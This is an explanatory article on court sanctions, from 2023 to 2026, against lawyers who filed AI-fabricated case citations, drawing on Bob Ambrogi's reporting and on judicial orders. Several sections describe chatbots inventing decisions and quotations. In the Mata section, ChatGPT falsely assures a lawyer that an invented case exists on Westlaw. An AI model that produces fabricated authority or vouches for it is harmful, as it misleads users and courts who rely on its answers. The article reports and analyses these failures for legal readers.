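# Bob Ambrogi's reporting on court sanctions for AI-fabricated citations, 2023 to 2025

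## Who Bob Ambrogi is and what counts as a fabricated citation

Bob Ambrogi is an American lawyer and journalist who covers legal technology. Since 2023 he has reported repeatedly on court papers that cite decisions an AI chatbot made up and nobody looked up before filing. Such filings have become common. One public tracker listed 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations by October 2026, according to *Commit or Abstain?* (2026).

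Ambrogi earned his law degree at Boston College in 1980 and spent much of his career at legal newspapers. By his own account, his jobs included the top editing positions at *Massachusetts Lawyers Weekly* and *The National Law Journal*. His blog, LawSites, grew out of his 2001 book, a guide to legal websites. According to the ABA Journal, he found it easier to keep the guide current online than to print a second edition. He has written LawSites since 2002. He also hosts Legaltech Week, which *Bob Ambrogi*, a profile from IAALS at the University of Denver, describes as a weekly roundtable of legal technology journalists.

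### Mata v. Avianca

Mata v. Avianca, a case in federal court in Manhattan, first drew Ambrogi's attention to the problem. Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca over an injury from a metal serving cart, and Avianca argued that he had sued too late. His lawyer Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT to look for precedents, and a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the resulting filing on March 1, 2023, without reading any of the cases it cited. Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of those cases, but Schwartz and LoDuca did not withdraw the filing. When the judge ordered LoDuca in April to produce the decisions, he got extra time by falsely saying he was on vacation, then filed excerpts that ChatGPT had generated. Schwartz did not admit where the cases came from until May 25, after the judge had raised the possibility of sanctions. Judge P. Kevin Castel (2023), in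 *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*, found bad faith, meaning knowing or deliberate misconduct rather than carelessness, and imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm jointly. He also ordered them to write to their client and to every judge falsely named as having written one of the opinions. Castel wrote that if they had admitted the truth in March or April, "the record now would look quite different". Ambrogi's panel, Legaltech Week (2023), listed the matter as "The Bogus Cases Case".

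In *Court Imposes Sanctions on Lawyers Who Filed Bogus Cases*, Ambrogi (2023) reported the penalty, quoted the judge at length on the lawyers' conduct, linked to the opinion and added almost no comment. He was less patient two years later in LawSites' *AI Hallucinations Strike Again* (2025), where he wondered how many more judges would have to impose sanctions before lawyers heeded the warning.

### How a model invents a citation

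A language model such as the one behind ChatGPT generates text from patterns it learned from a very large body of writing, and it does not look anything up unless it uses a search tool. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain why this produces confident falsehoods even when the training text contains no errors. A model that cannot reliably tell valid statements from invalid ones cannot reliably write only valid ones. They prove that its error rate when writing statements is, roughly, at least twice its error rate when judging them. Statements are easy to judge when the facts follow a rule, as spelling largely does, but birthdays follow no rule, so a model cannot work one out from a person's name. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong after this first stage of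 training.

A case citation combines a regular format with arbitrary details. In Mata, ChatGPT invented Varghese v. China Southern Airlines Co., Ltd., 925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019). The citation lists the parties, the volume (925) and first page (1339) in the third series of the Federal Reporter, which publishes federal appeals decisions, and the court and year. An airline is a likely defendant in a dispute about a flight, but the page a case starts on is arbitrary, like a birthday. A model can therefore produce a citation that looks right while filling in the arbitrary details with likely values.

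Later training is supposed to reduce such errors, but Kalai and colleagues argue that it often fails to because most tests give a model one point for a correct answer and none for "I don't know". A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an otherwise similar one that abstains when uncertain.

Schwartz's chat history shows that he first asked ChatGPT to argue that an airline's bankruptcy pauses the time limit for claims under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. ChatGPT produced a general discussion that cited no cases. When he then asked for supporting case law, specific holdings and more cases, the chatbot, in Castel's words, "complied by making them up".

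How often this happens depends heavily on the model. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave 92 legal drafting requests to eight successive ChatGPT models and checked more than 8,000 citations. The share that pointed to no real case, or put one case's name on another's number, fell from around 25% with GPT-3.5 to 1.23% with a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1, a model from late 2025. In more recent figures from *NitiBench+* (2026), a test on Thai law, the 13 proprietary models invented few or no references when they cited from memory, while some small open models invented about a fifth of theirs. That test covered sections of statutes, though, and its results may not carry over to American case law, which is much more scattered.

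In principle, a lawyer can check a citation simply by entering its volume and page number in Westlaw, a subscription database, or CourtListener, a free one, and reading what comes up. The citation given for Varghese belongs to a different case, J.D. v. Azar, and the docket number on the supposed opinion belongs to a third. The appeals court's clerk confirmed that no party named Varghese had appeared there since electronic filing began in 2010. The text also had warning signs, as the plaintiff changes partway through and the opinion breaks off without a conclusion.

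Searching for a case to check that it exists can go wrong, because a failed search can have an innocent explanation. Schwartz searched for Varghese and could not find it. He testified that he supposed the case might be unpublished or hard to access. Asking ChatGPT did not help either, because it responded that Varghese was real and available on Westlaw.

### Rule 11 and the order to show cause

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure already covered fabricated citations. Under the rule, whoever signs or files a court paper vouches, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", that its legal contentions rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it. Castel applied the rule to opinions made up by ChatGPT, reasoning that a fake opinion is not existing law. A lawyer can also violate the rule by continuing to rely on a paper after learning that it is wrong.

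Either the opposing side or the judge can initiate sanctions under Rule 11. An opponent must first notify the filer and wait 21 days, during which the filer can avoid the motion by withdrawing or correcting the paper. A judge acting without a motion issues an order to show cause, which describes the suspected violation and requires the lawyer to explain why a penalty should not follow. In Mata, *Order to Show Cause* (Castel, 2023) gave LoDuca from May 4 to May 26 to answer in writing and set a hearing for June 8.

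A lawyer facing such an order does not get 21 days to withdraw or correct the filing, and the rule's drafters expected judges to issue these orders mainly in situations close to contempt of court. Some appeals courts, including the Second Circuit, which covers New York, have concluded that judges need proof of bad faith to impose sanctions on their own initiative. Sloppy research alone would not have been enough, so Castel spent many pages on what Schwartz and LoDuca knew.

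Rodriguez (2026), in *Harboring No Hallucinations*, thinks the bad-faith requirement is a mistake. Rule 11 had a bad-faith test from 1938, and for four decades courts rarely imposed sanctions under it. A 1983 amendment replaced that test with objective reasonableness, and Rodriguez finds little in the rule's text or later history to justify bringing it back. The case for the bad-faith test is that a judge acting alone is accuser, fact finder and sentencer at once, and that lawyers need room to press unpopular arguments. The second reason seems weak when the cases are invented, since no honest argument depends on an invented case.

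A penalty under Rule 11 must be no harsher than deterrence requires. Judges can strike the paper, reprimand the lawyer, order training, impose a fine payable to the court or refer the lawyer to disciplinary authorities. Some have revoked a lawyer's pro hac vice admission, which is permission for a lawyer licensed elsewhere to appear in a particular case. The rule lets a judge award the other side's legal fees only if that side asked for sanctions, though courts also have inherent powers outside the rule. In the federal cases that Rodriguez collected, fines on individual lawyers ran from $250 to $7,500. Fee awards can be much larger. The May 2025 post on LawSites reported one of $31,100 against two firms.

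### Four kinds of citation error

A fabricated citation is a reference in a court paper to a decision that does not exist. When AI produced it, lawyers and judges also call it a hallucinated citation. Three other errors turn up in the same papers:

- **An invented quotation.** The case is real but the quoted words are not in it. Liu and colleagues give the example of a filing that quoted Chambers v. NASCO, a 1991 Supreme Court decision, for a sentence about courts' power to police themselves. The sentence does not appear there.
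- **A misrepresented case.** The case is real but does not support the point. In a Toronto matter that Ambrogi covered in May 2025, the judge found a real case that the lawyer had cited for the opposite of what it held, in a brief that also cited cases that did not exist.
- **A garbled reference.** The source is real and relevant, but the title, names or numbers are wrong.

The differences can affect whether a court sanctions a lawyer. Castel quoted an earlier ruling that "merely incorrect legal statements" are not sanctionable under the relevant part of Rule 11. A lawyer who misreads a real case may therefore have a defense that seems unavailable to one who cites a nonexistent case.

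They also affect the count. In the brief behind the $31,100 award, about nine of 27 citations were wrong in some way, but only two cited nonexistent cases. Even for Mata the numbers vary. Rodriguez counts nine fictitious cases, while Castel's order records six that the lawyers admitted ChatGPT had generated. Rodriguez's figure looks too high, because nine is the number of decisions the judge ordered LoDuca to produce, and Schwartz testified that he had authenticated two of the cases ChatGPT gave him.

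One of those nine, Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines, is close to a garbled citation, which leads to the source the writer meant once someone corrects the names and numbers. The Supreme Court did decide a case of that name in 1996. But the filing in Mata cited a 2008 decision from a different court, at a page that belongs to another case, and the invented Varghese opinion relied on it for a point about bankruptcy that the real Zicherman never discussed. The citation is fabricated because correcting it would not have led to a decision that said what the lawyers needed.

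### The Latham & Watkins footnote

A filing from the law firm Latham & Watkins tests that distinction. Music publishers had sued Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, over song lyrics, and the two sides disagreed about how large a sample of Claude's records Anthropic should hand over. Olivia Chen, a data scientist at Anthropic, submitted a declaration supporting a smaller sample. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic's attorney from Latham* (2025) reproduces one of her footnotes, which cited "A Statistician's Guide to Making Sound Inferences from Noisy Data", by Julien Dutant and Julia Staffel. At a hearing on May 13, 2025, the publishers' lawyers told the judge that the article did not exist and that its supposed authors had never worked together.

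Two days later, Dukanovic (2025) gave the firm's sworn explanation in *Declaration of Ivana Dukanovic Related to ECF No. 365*. A Latham associate had found a real article through Google by Owen McGrath and Kevin Burke on confidence intervals for rare events. Dukanovic gave Claude the link and asked for a properly formatted citation. The result had the right journal, year and link, but the wrong title and authors. Latham's checkers opened the link, confirmed that the article supported Chen's point and corrected the volume and page numbers, but did not notice that the footnote gave the wrong title.

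The publishers did not accept that this was a slip. In their reply, Concord Music (2025) called the information fabricated and pointed out that the real article gave a margin of error of 10% to 50%, not the 25% that Chen proposed. That is a fair criticism of how much the article proves, but 25% is within the range, and citing a real article that only loosely supports a claim is different from citing a source that does not exist.

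In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Joint Discovery Submissions* (2025), issued on May 23, Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen called the error "a plain and simple AI hallucination" but gave weight to the fact that the article existed, the footnote linked to it and a person had found it. The issue was serious, she wrote, "if not quite so grave as it at first appeared". She was still troubled by the manual check because she could not see how a human reader had missed a completely different title. She struck the paragraph containing the footnote and said the error undermined the credibility of Chen's whole declaration, which she took into account when deciding on the sample. Anthropic had asked for a 25% margin of error and the publishers for 5%. She settled on about 11.3%, which meant a sample of five million records.

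She imposed no fine, and her order does not mention Rule 11, which does not cover discovery disputes like this one. ArcaMax carried a press report that Dukanovic and her firm appeared to have escaped sanctions. That is true of monetary sanctions, though striking a paper is itself one of the penalties available under Rule 11.

The footnote was a garbled reference rather than a fabricated citation, because a reader who looks up the correct title and authors will find the article. It was still hallucinated, since that word describes how the text was produced, and Claude made up the title and authors.

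### Posts and episodes

Ambrogi's coverage of fabricated citations includes at least these items. The dates for Legaltech Week are those of posting.

- June 8, 2023, Legaltech Week: "The Bogus Cases Case", a topic that Ambrogi and fellow panelist Joe Patrice chose
- June 13, 2023, Legaltech Week: "Sanction hearing in Bogus Cases Case"
- June 2023, LawSites: a replay of that second episode, with the audience's chat
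- June 2023, LawSites: the report on the Mata sanctions
- June 29, 2023, Legaltech Week: "Sanctions for the bogus cases attorneys"
- May 2025, LawSites: the post on the $31,100 award and the Toronto case

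## Ignorance, candour and disputed explanations, from Michael Cohen to Mike Lindell's lawyers

Once a judge establishes that a cited case does not exist, the filer has to explain how it got into the filing. How much the explanation helps depends largely on whether the filer knew that AI can invent cases, whether anyone checked the citations, and whether the filer was candid once asked. In the cases below, a failure to check was usually enough for a penalty. Ignorance and a prompt apology spared a lawyer any penalty in only one of them, where the judge could not impose sanctions without finding bad faith.

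### Michael Cohen's motion

Michael Cohen, once Donald Trump's personal lawyer, pleaded guilty in 2018 to tax evasion, campaign finance violations and lying to banks and Congress. His sentence included three years of supervised release after prison. On November 29, 2023, his lawyer David Schwartz (not the Steven Schwartz of Mata v. Avianca) filed Cohen's fourth request to end that supervision early. The motion described three nonexistent decisions as grants of early release that the federal appeals court in New York had upheld.

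The prosecutors opposed the motion without noticing the fabricated citations. E. Danya Perry, a lawyer who had since joined Cohen's legal team, told the court in a footnote that she had been "unable to verify" them. On December 12 the judge, Jesse Furman, ordered Schwartz to explain the citations and what part Cohen had played. Legal IT Insider's *Gen AI fabricates case law again* reported that Schwartz first tried to claim attorney-client privilege, but he accepted responsibility in a declaration submitted on December 15.

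Cohen had shown a draft of the motion to Perry before she formally joined the case. He passed on her comments, including one that the motion should cite a few decisions granting early release. On November 25 Cohen emailed Schwartz three cases with summaries. He had found them with Google Bard, a chatbot that he took for "a super-charged search engine". He had no access to Westlaw and said he trusted Schwartz to vet whatever he sent. Schwartz assumed that the cases came from Perry and, because of her reputation, did not look them up. He said he would have researched them if he had known they came from Cohen.

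Schwartz remembered Cohen telling him that Perry would provide cases, but Cohen denied it. The judge thought the disagreement made no difference, because Perry's comments on the draft already gave Schwartz an honest reason to think the cases were hers.

In his March 2024 *Opinion and Order*, Judge Jesse Furman declined to sanction either man. He considered Rule 11 (by analogy, since it covers only civil cases), a federal statute on lawyers' misconduct and the court's inherent power, and concluded that each required bad faith here. He was acting on his own initiative because Perry, who had spotted the problem, represented the same client as Schwartz and did not ask for sanctions.

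Furman called the citations "embarrassing and certainly negligent, perhaps even grossly negligent", but he believed that Schwartz had not meant to deceive anyone. Perry had argued that "even a quick read" should have raised suspicion. Furman thought this showed extreme carelessness at most, and he noted that the prosecutors had presumably read the motion more closely and seen nothing wrong. He also pointed out that the invented cases supported the uncontroversial point that judges sometimes end supervised release early, and that Perry had cited many real cases for it. This seems the better reason to believe Schwartz, since a lawyer who wanted to mislead a court would have little to gain by inventing authority that he could easily have found.

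Cohen, a disbarred lawyer, claimed he had mistaken Bard for a search engine. Judge Furman found this surprising after so much press coverage, but he had no basis to think Cohen knew the cases were fake. He reasoned that it would have been irrational for Cohen to give fake cases to a lawyer who would probably discover them. As a client, Cohen was also entitled to rely on his lawyer, and the order to show cause had not warned him that he might face sanctions himself.

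Cohen lost the motion anyway, for reasons unrelated to the citations. He had testified in October 2023 that he lied to a judge when he pleaded guilty to tax evasion, and Schwartz had offered that testimony as evidence of Cohen's respect for the law.

Legaltech Week discussed the filing on December 15, 2023, the day of Schwartz's declaration. Chartable's *December 15, 2023* (2023), a podcast listing, titles the segment "Let's all blame Schwartz!" and lists it as Joe Patrice's pick. Ambrogi's pick was a searchable catalog of custom chatbots for law and tax.

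### Smith v. Farwell

In February 2024, a month before the Cohen ruling, Ambrogi wrote on LawSites that generative AI might "weed out the lazy and incompetent lawyers". He thought that after all the publicity about Mata, most lawyers should have known to check ChatGPT's output. One of the two new cases he reported, Smith v. Farwell in the Massachusetts Superior Court, closely resembles the Cohen matter, except that the lawyer paid a fine.

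Judge Brian Davis noticed that citations in the plaintiff's papers "seemed amiss" and spent several hours looking for the cases. He could not find three of them. When Davis asked at a hearing how those citations had got into the papers, the plaintiff's lawyer said he had no idea, and Davis told him to find out. The lawyer then wrote that someone in his office had used an AI system he did not identify, and apologized for not verifying the results. Davis meanwhile found a fourth fictitious case.

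An associate and two recent law graduates, not yet admitted to practice, had prepared the papers. The lawyer had read them for style, grammar and flow, but had not checked the citations. He did not know that his associate had used AI, or that AI could produce false information.

Davis believed the lawyer and accepted that he was sincerely sorry. He distinguished the case from Mata, where the lawyers had compounded their mistakes. But the Massachusetts version of Rule 11 also requires a reasonable inquiry, and Davis wrote that "no inquiry is not a reasonable inquiry." He fined the lawyer $2,000, payable to the court.

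The lawyers' conduct does not seem to explain why this one paid $2,000 and Schwartz paid nothing. Both relied on research that they thought came from colleagues, neither checked it, and both judges accepted that the mistake was honest. The outcomes differed because Davis asked whether the lawyer had made any inquiry, while Furman had to ask whether Schwartz had acted in bad faith. Furman agreed that reviewing the citations was plainly Schwartz's job, so Schwartz would probably have paid something under Davis's approach. The comparison supports Rodriguez's objection to the bad-faith requirement, which let Schwartz avoid a sanction for an omission he called "completely unacceptable".

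Candour also matters differently under the two approaches. If a judge must find bad faith before imposing a penalty, a lawyer's conduct after the problem comes to light may be the best evidence of what he knew beforehand, and it can decide whether he is penalised at all. For Davis, candour could only reduce the amount of the penalty.

Davis also wrote that, as the dangers of AI become better known, a defense based on ignorance "will be less credible, and likely less successful".

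### Kruse v. Karlen

The other case in Ambrogi's February 2024 post involved Jonathan Karlen, a non-lawyer who represented himself in the Missouri Court of Appeals. Of the 24 cases cited in his brief, 22 were fictitious, and the two real ones did not support his argument. Ambrogi thought fictitious case names such as Smith v. ABC Corporation and Jones v. XYZ Corporation should have been enough to raise suspicion.

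Karlen apologized in his reply brief. He said he had hired a consultant online to write the brief and had not known that the consultant would use AI. The consultant, he said, had claimed to be a lawyer licensed in California. The court held that filing bogus citations "for any reason cannot be countenanced", dismissed his appeal and ordered him to pay $10,000 toward his opponent's legal fees.

Karlen, like Cohen, offered the excuse that he had relied on someone he took to be a lawyer. But Cohen had a lawyer of record who signed the motion and answered for it. Karlen filed the brief in his own name and certified that it complied with the court's rules, and no one else was before the court to take the blame. That is a sound reason to hold him responsible, but it is less clear that it justifies a sum five times what the Massachusetts lawyer paid, given that Karlen had no legal training.

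The $10,000 was only partly a penalty for fake citations. The court based the award on its finding that the whole appeal was frivolous. Karlen's brief also broke other rules, and the court had already extended his deadlines several times. But the court also said it wanted the award to send a message about citing real and accurate authority.

### Ko v. Li

Claims of ignorance had become less plausible by May 2025, when Ambrogi reported on Ko v. Li in Toronto. Jisuh Lee, a lawyer appearing before Judge Fred Myers of the Ontario Superior Court, had filed a factum (a written argument) that cited two nonexistent cases. When Myers asked whether she had used AI to prepare it, she said that her office did not usually use AI but that she would check with her clerk, according to LawSites. She could not produce the cases or supply corrected citations.

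After the hearing, Myers found another nonexistent case and a real one that Lee had misrepresented. He wrote that she "might not have checked" the cases before relying on them in writing and again in oral argument. He ordered her to show cause why he should not hold her in contempt, which is more serious than a Rule 11 fine, and said she would have a fair opportunity to submit evidence.

Ambrogi's account ends with that order. Lee's first answer is weak evidence of whether she was being candid. A lawyer who learns of a false citation during a hearing may honestly not know where it came from, and the lawyer in Smith v. Farwell had also begun by saying he had no idea. His later letter and testimony persuaded the judge. Contempt would depend on what Lee had known and done, but Myers described a simpler duty. He wrote that lawyers must read cases before submitting them and, at the barest minimum,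 must not submit cases that do not exist.

### The wrong draft in Coomer v. Lindell

Christopher Kachouroff made a fuller admission when a judge questioned him in April 2025, and then largely withdrew it. He was lead counsel for Mike Lindell, the chief executive of the bedding company MyPillow. Eric Coomer, a former executive of the voting machine company Dominion, had sued Lindell and two of his companies for defamation over accusations that Coomer helped rig the 2020 presidential election.

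A brief filed on February 25, 2025, about what evidence the jury should hear, contained nearly 30 defective citations. Some misquoted real cases or credited them to the wrong court, and at least three referred to cases that did not exist. At a pretrial conference, Judge Nina Wang let Kachouroff finish his argument before she asked about the citations. He said that he had drafted the brief himself, "and then we ran it through AI". He had left the citation check to his co-counsel, Jennifer DeMaster, but told the judge, "I am responsible for it not being checked." He also agreed that using AI did not excuse him from Rule 11.

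Wang issued an order to show cause on April 23. Two days later both lawyers gave a different explanation. They said they had checked the citations and corrected the brief, but someone had then filed an earlier draft by mistake. Kachouroff had been on vacation in Mexico with poor internet service, so DeMaster had run the citations through Westlaw while they talked by phone. They attached what they called the correct version. Kachouroff added that he had suggested at the conference that the filed document must have been a draft. He also said it was unfair of the judge to question him so rapidly about a document that confused him.

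Mistakes of this kind do happen, and the story was specific enough to test. Wang (2025), in *Order*, compared it with the lawyers' emails and drafts and rejected it. Several details counted against them:

- DeMaster emailed Kachouroff a file marked "final revisions" late in the afternoon before the filing. He said this was the final version that he had printed out and reviewed. It was substantially the same as the brief they filed, and it cited the same three nonexistent cases.
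- No email or other record from the time showed the supposedly correct version passing between the lawyers. Notes attached to a marked-up copy said that they had worked on it on April 24 and completed it on April 25, just after the judge's order. Wang assumed that they would call those dates a typing error.
- The Westlaw report that they offered as proof of checking came from the flawed version.
- The supposedly correct version named the court as the "District of Cite District", although the earlier drafts had the right name. It also called the plaintiff "Dr. Coomer", a title that Kachouroff had objected to at the conference.
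- Wang had not mentioned two of the errors at the conference. Both were still in the corrected version, along with some that she had mentioned.

The first two points are the most damaging. A template could explain a badly formatted heading, but a lawyer who says he carefully reviewed the final text cannot easily blame a wrong draft when that text contains the same invented cases. Wang cited contradictory statements and a lack of evidence in finding herself unpersuaded that the correct version had been ready to file in February, but she did not find that the lawyers had created it after the fact.

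Neither lawyer could plausibly claim ignorance. Kachouroff listed ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity among the tools he used in his practice. He declared that he did not rely on AI to find cases, but DeMaster's declaration said he had told her before the filing that some citations were "likely from AI drafts" and that he wanted them out. They had suspected the problem and could have checked the citations on Westlaw, but they still submitted the invented cases to the court.

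Kachouroff also said such errors were a departure from his usual practice. In response, Wang pointed to a Wisconsin case where, seven days after her order to show cause, the same lawyers had filed corrections to two earlier briefs. The corrections removed citations to nonexistent cases and fixed an invented quotation.

In July 2025 Wang ordered Kachouroff and his firm to pay $3,000 together, and DeMaster to pay another $3,000, which she described as the least severe penalty adequate to deter and punish them. Though she had raised the matter herself, she made no finding of bad faith and sanctioned the lawyers because they had not acted reasonably in vouching for the brief. She did not penalize Lindell or his companies, because Kachouroff had not told them that he used AI. The lawyers' disputed explanation seems to have added little to the penalties. Each was only $1,000 more than the penalty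 for the Massachusetts lawyer whose judge believed everything he said, though different courts set the amounts.

### The second fine

It did not deter Kachouroff for long. After a jury awarded Coomer $2.3 million, he asked the court to increase the punitive damages. The first page of the brief opposing the increase stated that the Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose rulings bind judges in Colorado, had recognized in Capital Solutions v. Konica Minolta that a jury's decision on the amount is "entitled to finality".

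The Gazette's *Federal judge proposes sanctions against Mike Lindell's lawyers for continued fake citations* (2026) reported that Capital Solutions did not exist. The case does exist, and the brief gave the right volume and page numbers. But it was decided by a federal trial court in Kansas, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado (2026) explained in an order on March 25. Any lawyer should have known from the citation that a trial court decided it, because the citation refers to the Federal Supplement, which publishes trial court decisions. The brief also misdescribed the ruling, which was about whether a jury should set the amount of punitive damages in the first place, not whether a judge may change the amount afterward.

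None of the cases was invented this time, but Wang had already sanctioned the same lawyers for attributing decisions to the wrong court. She proposed fining Kachouroff, DeMaster and Lindell's company FrankSpeech $5,000 jointly, and asked why she should not refer the two lawyers to the disciplinary authorities in their home states.

Kachouroff conceded a "real error" but said he did not know how it had happened. He said he had checked the citations and that the only generative AI he had used was Westlaw's, for research. Wang was not convinced, and in early May 2026 she sanctioned him again despite his claim of human error (Keckley, 2026, *Mike Lindell's Atty Sanctioned Again For False Case Citation*).

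Reason's *$5K Sanctions for Repeated Mis-Citation in Coomer v. Lindell* gives Wang's reasons at length. The brief named the wrong court twice in one sentence, and the 2025 brief had contained the same kind of mistake, attributing a Kentucky decision to Colorado and a Fourth Circuit decision to the Tenth. Wang thought a human lawyer would not make such an error. That goes too far, because Kansas lies within the Tenth Circuit and a hurried lawyer could confuse a Kansas court with the Tenth Circuit without AI. That mistake is much easier to make than attributing a Kentucky decision to Colorado.

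Kachouroff's own statements gave her better grounds for doubt. In 2025 he had sworn that he did not use AI to find cases, but he now called the earlier mistake an "AI generated error" to show that the new one was different. He also kept insisting that Capital Solutions supported his argument after Wang had pointed him to a Supreme Court decision that contradicted it.

The second fine did not depend on whether AI had caused the mistake. Wang reasoned that even a glance at the first page would have revealed it, so Kachouroff could not have reviewed the brief properly. She ordered him to pay $5,000, which she called a moderate increase. She decided against referring him to the Virginia bar because he said he had stepped back from trial work for health reasons and did not intend to return.

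## Who answers when several lawyers sign, and when the firm is large

Large law firms have filed fabricated citations, even though several people usually handle a brief and the firm is likely to have research databases and written rules on AI. In the three cases below, nobody looked up the invented decisions before filing, often because each lawyer assumed that a colleague had.

Rule 11 makes that assumption a weak excuse. In Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group (1989), the Supreme Court called the signer's duty under the rule a "personal, nondelegable responsibility". A signer can let a colleague do the research but still answers for the result. The Court also held that judges could punish only the lawyer who signed, not the firm. But since a 1993 amendment, judges must hold a firm jointly responsible for its lawyers' violations "absent exceptional circumstances". The rule does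 not define that phrase, as Judge Kelly Rankin of the U.S. District Court for the District of Wyoming noted in *Order on Sanctions and Other Disciplinary Action* (2025).

### Wadsworth v. Walmart

Rankin's order concerned Morgan & Morgan, which Ambrogi described as the 42nd largest US law firm by headcount. The firm represented a family suing Walmart and Jetson Electric Bikes over a fire. In January 2025 the family's lawyers filed motions in limine, which ask a judge to decide before trial what the jury may hear. The motions cited nine cases, eight of which did not exist.

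Rudwin Ayala, the lead lawyer, had written a draft and uploaded it to MX2.law, the firm's in-house AI tool. Ambrogi's February 2025 post on LawSites quotes two of Ayala's prompts, including "add more case law regarding motions in limine". In another, which Rankin reproduced, Ayala asked for a paragraph, supported by Wyoming federal cases, to keep out any suggestion that a discarded cigarette had started the fire. Like Steven Schwartz in Mata, he asked for authority to support an argument he had already chosen, and he did not check the tool's response.

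The motions also carried the names of T. Michael Morgan, Ayala's supervisor, and Taly Goody, the local lawyer with her own firm who had sponsored both men's admission to the case. LawSites reported that all three signed, which is true only formally, because Morgan's and Goody's electronic signatures were on the motions but apparently neither had seen the text. Neither claimed that Ayala had used their names without permission. Morgan (2025) explained in *Declaration of T. Michael Morgan in Response to Order to Show Cause* that he had relied on a lawyer with 15 years' experience whose work had never raised concerns.

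Rankin found this understandable but no defense, because "blind reliance on another attorney" can itself violate Rule 11. Neither Morgan nor Goody had made any inquiry. Rankin thought the question would have been closer if they had, which suggests that a signer may rely on a colleague to some degree. Morgan said he would have insisted on full verification if he had known about the AI, but a reader could have become suspicious without knowing about it. The invented citations gave no page numbers for the points they supported, and they gave only a year where a citation copied from Westlaw or Lexis would have shown the full date.

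Rankin fined Ayala $3,000 and revoked his pro hac vice admission. Morgan and Goody paid $1,000 each. The judge gave all three credit for withdrawing the motions the day after his order to show cause, admitting the use of AI, paying the other side's fees and adding safeguards. He was generous about the timing, because the defendants had pointed to possible AI use eight days before his order and the lawyers apparently noticed nothing until he issued it.

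Rankin did not sanction Morgan & Morgan or order it to explain itself. The firm had trained its lawyers not to use the tool as Ayala did, and after the order to show cause it also made users acknowledge that they must verify the output. Rankin said he would probably have ordered similar measures, so anything more would be excessive. A further order might have achieved little, but that does not show an exceptional circumstance, because anyone would expect a large firm to train its staff and to tighten its rules after a mistake.

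### Morgan's application in Massachusetts

After he was fined, Morgan asked in 2026 to join the lawyers representing families who had sued Harvard over the alleged theft of body parts from cadavers donated to its medical school. Judge Kenneth Salinger of the Massachusetts Superior Court refused the request on May 18 in *Glenn Wilder and Others v. President & Fellows of Harvard College* (2026). Legaltech Week discussed the refusal.

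Salinger barred Morgan from the Harvard suit for two reasons, according to Massachusetts Lawyers Weekly's *Attorneys* (2026). Morgan had filed the application himself, which state law and court rules did not allow, and he had been sanctioned in Wyoming. He had disclosed the sanction but had not explained what he had changed since. Salinger called the omission "surprising. And troubling", according to Law360's *Morgan & Morgan Atty Barred From Harvard Suit Over AI Error*.

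ABA Journal's *Lawyer can't represent plaintiffs in morgue scandal because of past AI errors* quotes the firm's reply that Morgan had taken responsibility and introduced more safeguards. His Wyoming declaration supports that, but the safeguards he listed there were about AI. Salinger also wanted to know whether Morgan now reviewed the papers that went out over his signature, which he had not promised to do in Wyoming.

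On June 10 Salinger refused to vacate his decision and let Morgan withdraw the application. The families still had other lawyers, including three from Morgan's firm. Boston litigator Michael Rossi cautioned against reading the ruling as just another AI sanctions case, according to his firm's website (Conn Kavanaugh, *Michael Rossi Quoted in Massachusetts Lawyers Weekly*, 2026). He has a point, since Salinger was deciding whether to grant a privilege and the improper filing also counted against Morgan. Even so, Morgan's $1,000 fine for a motion he had not read helped keep him out of a major case more than a year later.

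### Lacey v. State Farm

In Lacey v. State Farm, one of the cases in Ambrogi's May 2025 post, the firms paid rather than the individual lawyers. Two firms, Ellis George and K&L Gates, represented Jackie Lacey in her suit against State Farm, her insurer. The parties disputed which internal documents State Farm could withhold as privileged. Michael Wilner, a retired magistrate judge, was handling such disputes as special master, a private appointee who exercises some of the court's powers.

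The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California (2025) published Wilner's order with the lawyers' sworn accounts attached. Trent Copeland, a partner at Ellis George, was preparing for a trial and had little time for the brief. He prepared an outline using two products for lawyers, CoCounsel and Westlaw Precision, as well as Google Gemini. On April 9 he emailed it to K&L Gates without mentioning AI.

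Keian Vahedy, an associate at K&L Gates, drafted the brief. He checked the cases he had found himself on Westlaw, but assumed someone had already checked Copeland's. Ryan Keech, a partner there, commented on the draft and presumed whoever finalized it would check the citations. Ellis George finalized the brief and filed it with Copeland's signature, and Copeland assumed the drafters had checked them.

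Wilner received the brief on April 14 and tried to read some of the decisions it cited. One was real but did not contain the quoted passage. Another, Booth v. Allstate, did not seem to exist. He emailed the lawyers at about four o'clock, and by about six they had filed a version without either problem. Vahedy told him that the references had been "inadvertently included". The new version still contained about half a dozen AI errors, and nobody mentioned AI until Wilner demanded a sworn explanation. A full check then found the rest of the nine or so faulty citations, including one to a second case that did not seem to exist, Davis v. City of Santa Ana.

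The record does not show which tool invented the two cases. Copeland could not tell whether a tool had produced the errors or he had introduced them while copying out his research. A copying mistake could explain a wrong page number, but it is a poor explanation for a case with a name, a citation and a quotation. The two firms also conceded in a joint response that the citations were AI-generated. No evidence connects Gemini to either case, though it may seem the most likely source because it was the only general-purpose tool of the three.

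Wilner wrote that the brief had left him "persuaded (or at least intrigued)" until he looked for the authorities, and that he had almost cited them in an order. Joe Patrice, in Above the Law's *Law Firms Use Artificial Intelligence To Earn Very Real $31K Sanction!*, hoped Wilner had not really come that close, since a judge ought to check cases before relying on them. Wilner did check and caught the problem the same day. But the prosecutors in Michael Cohen's case had missed three invented decisions, so courts cannot count on readers to notice fabricated citations.

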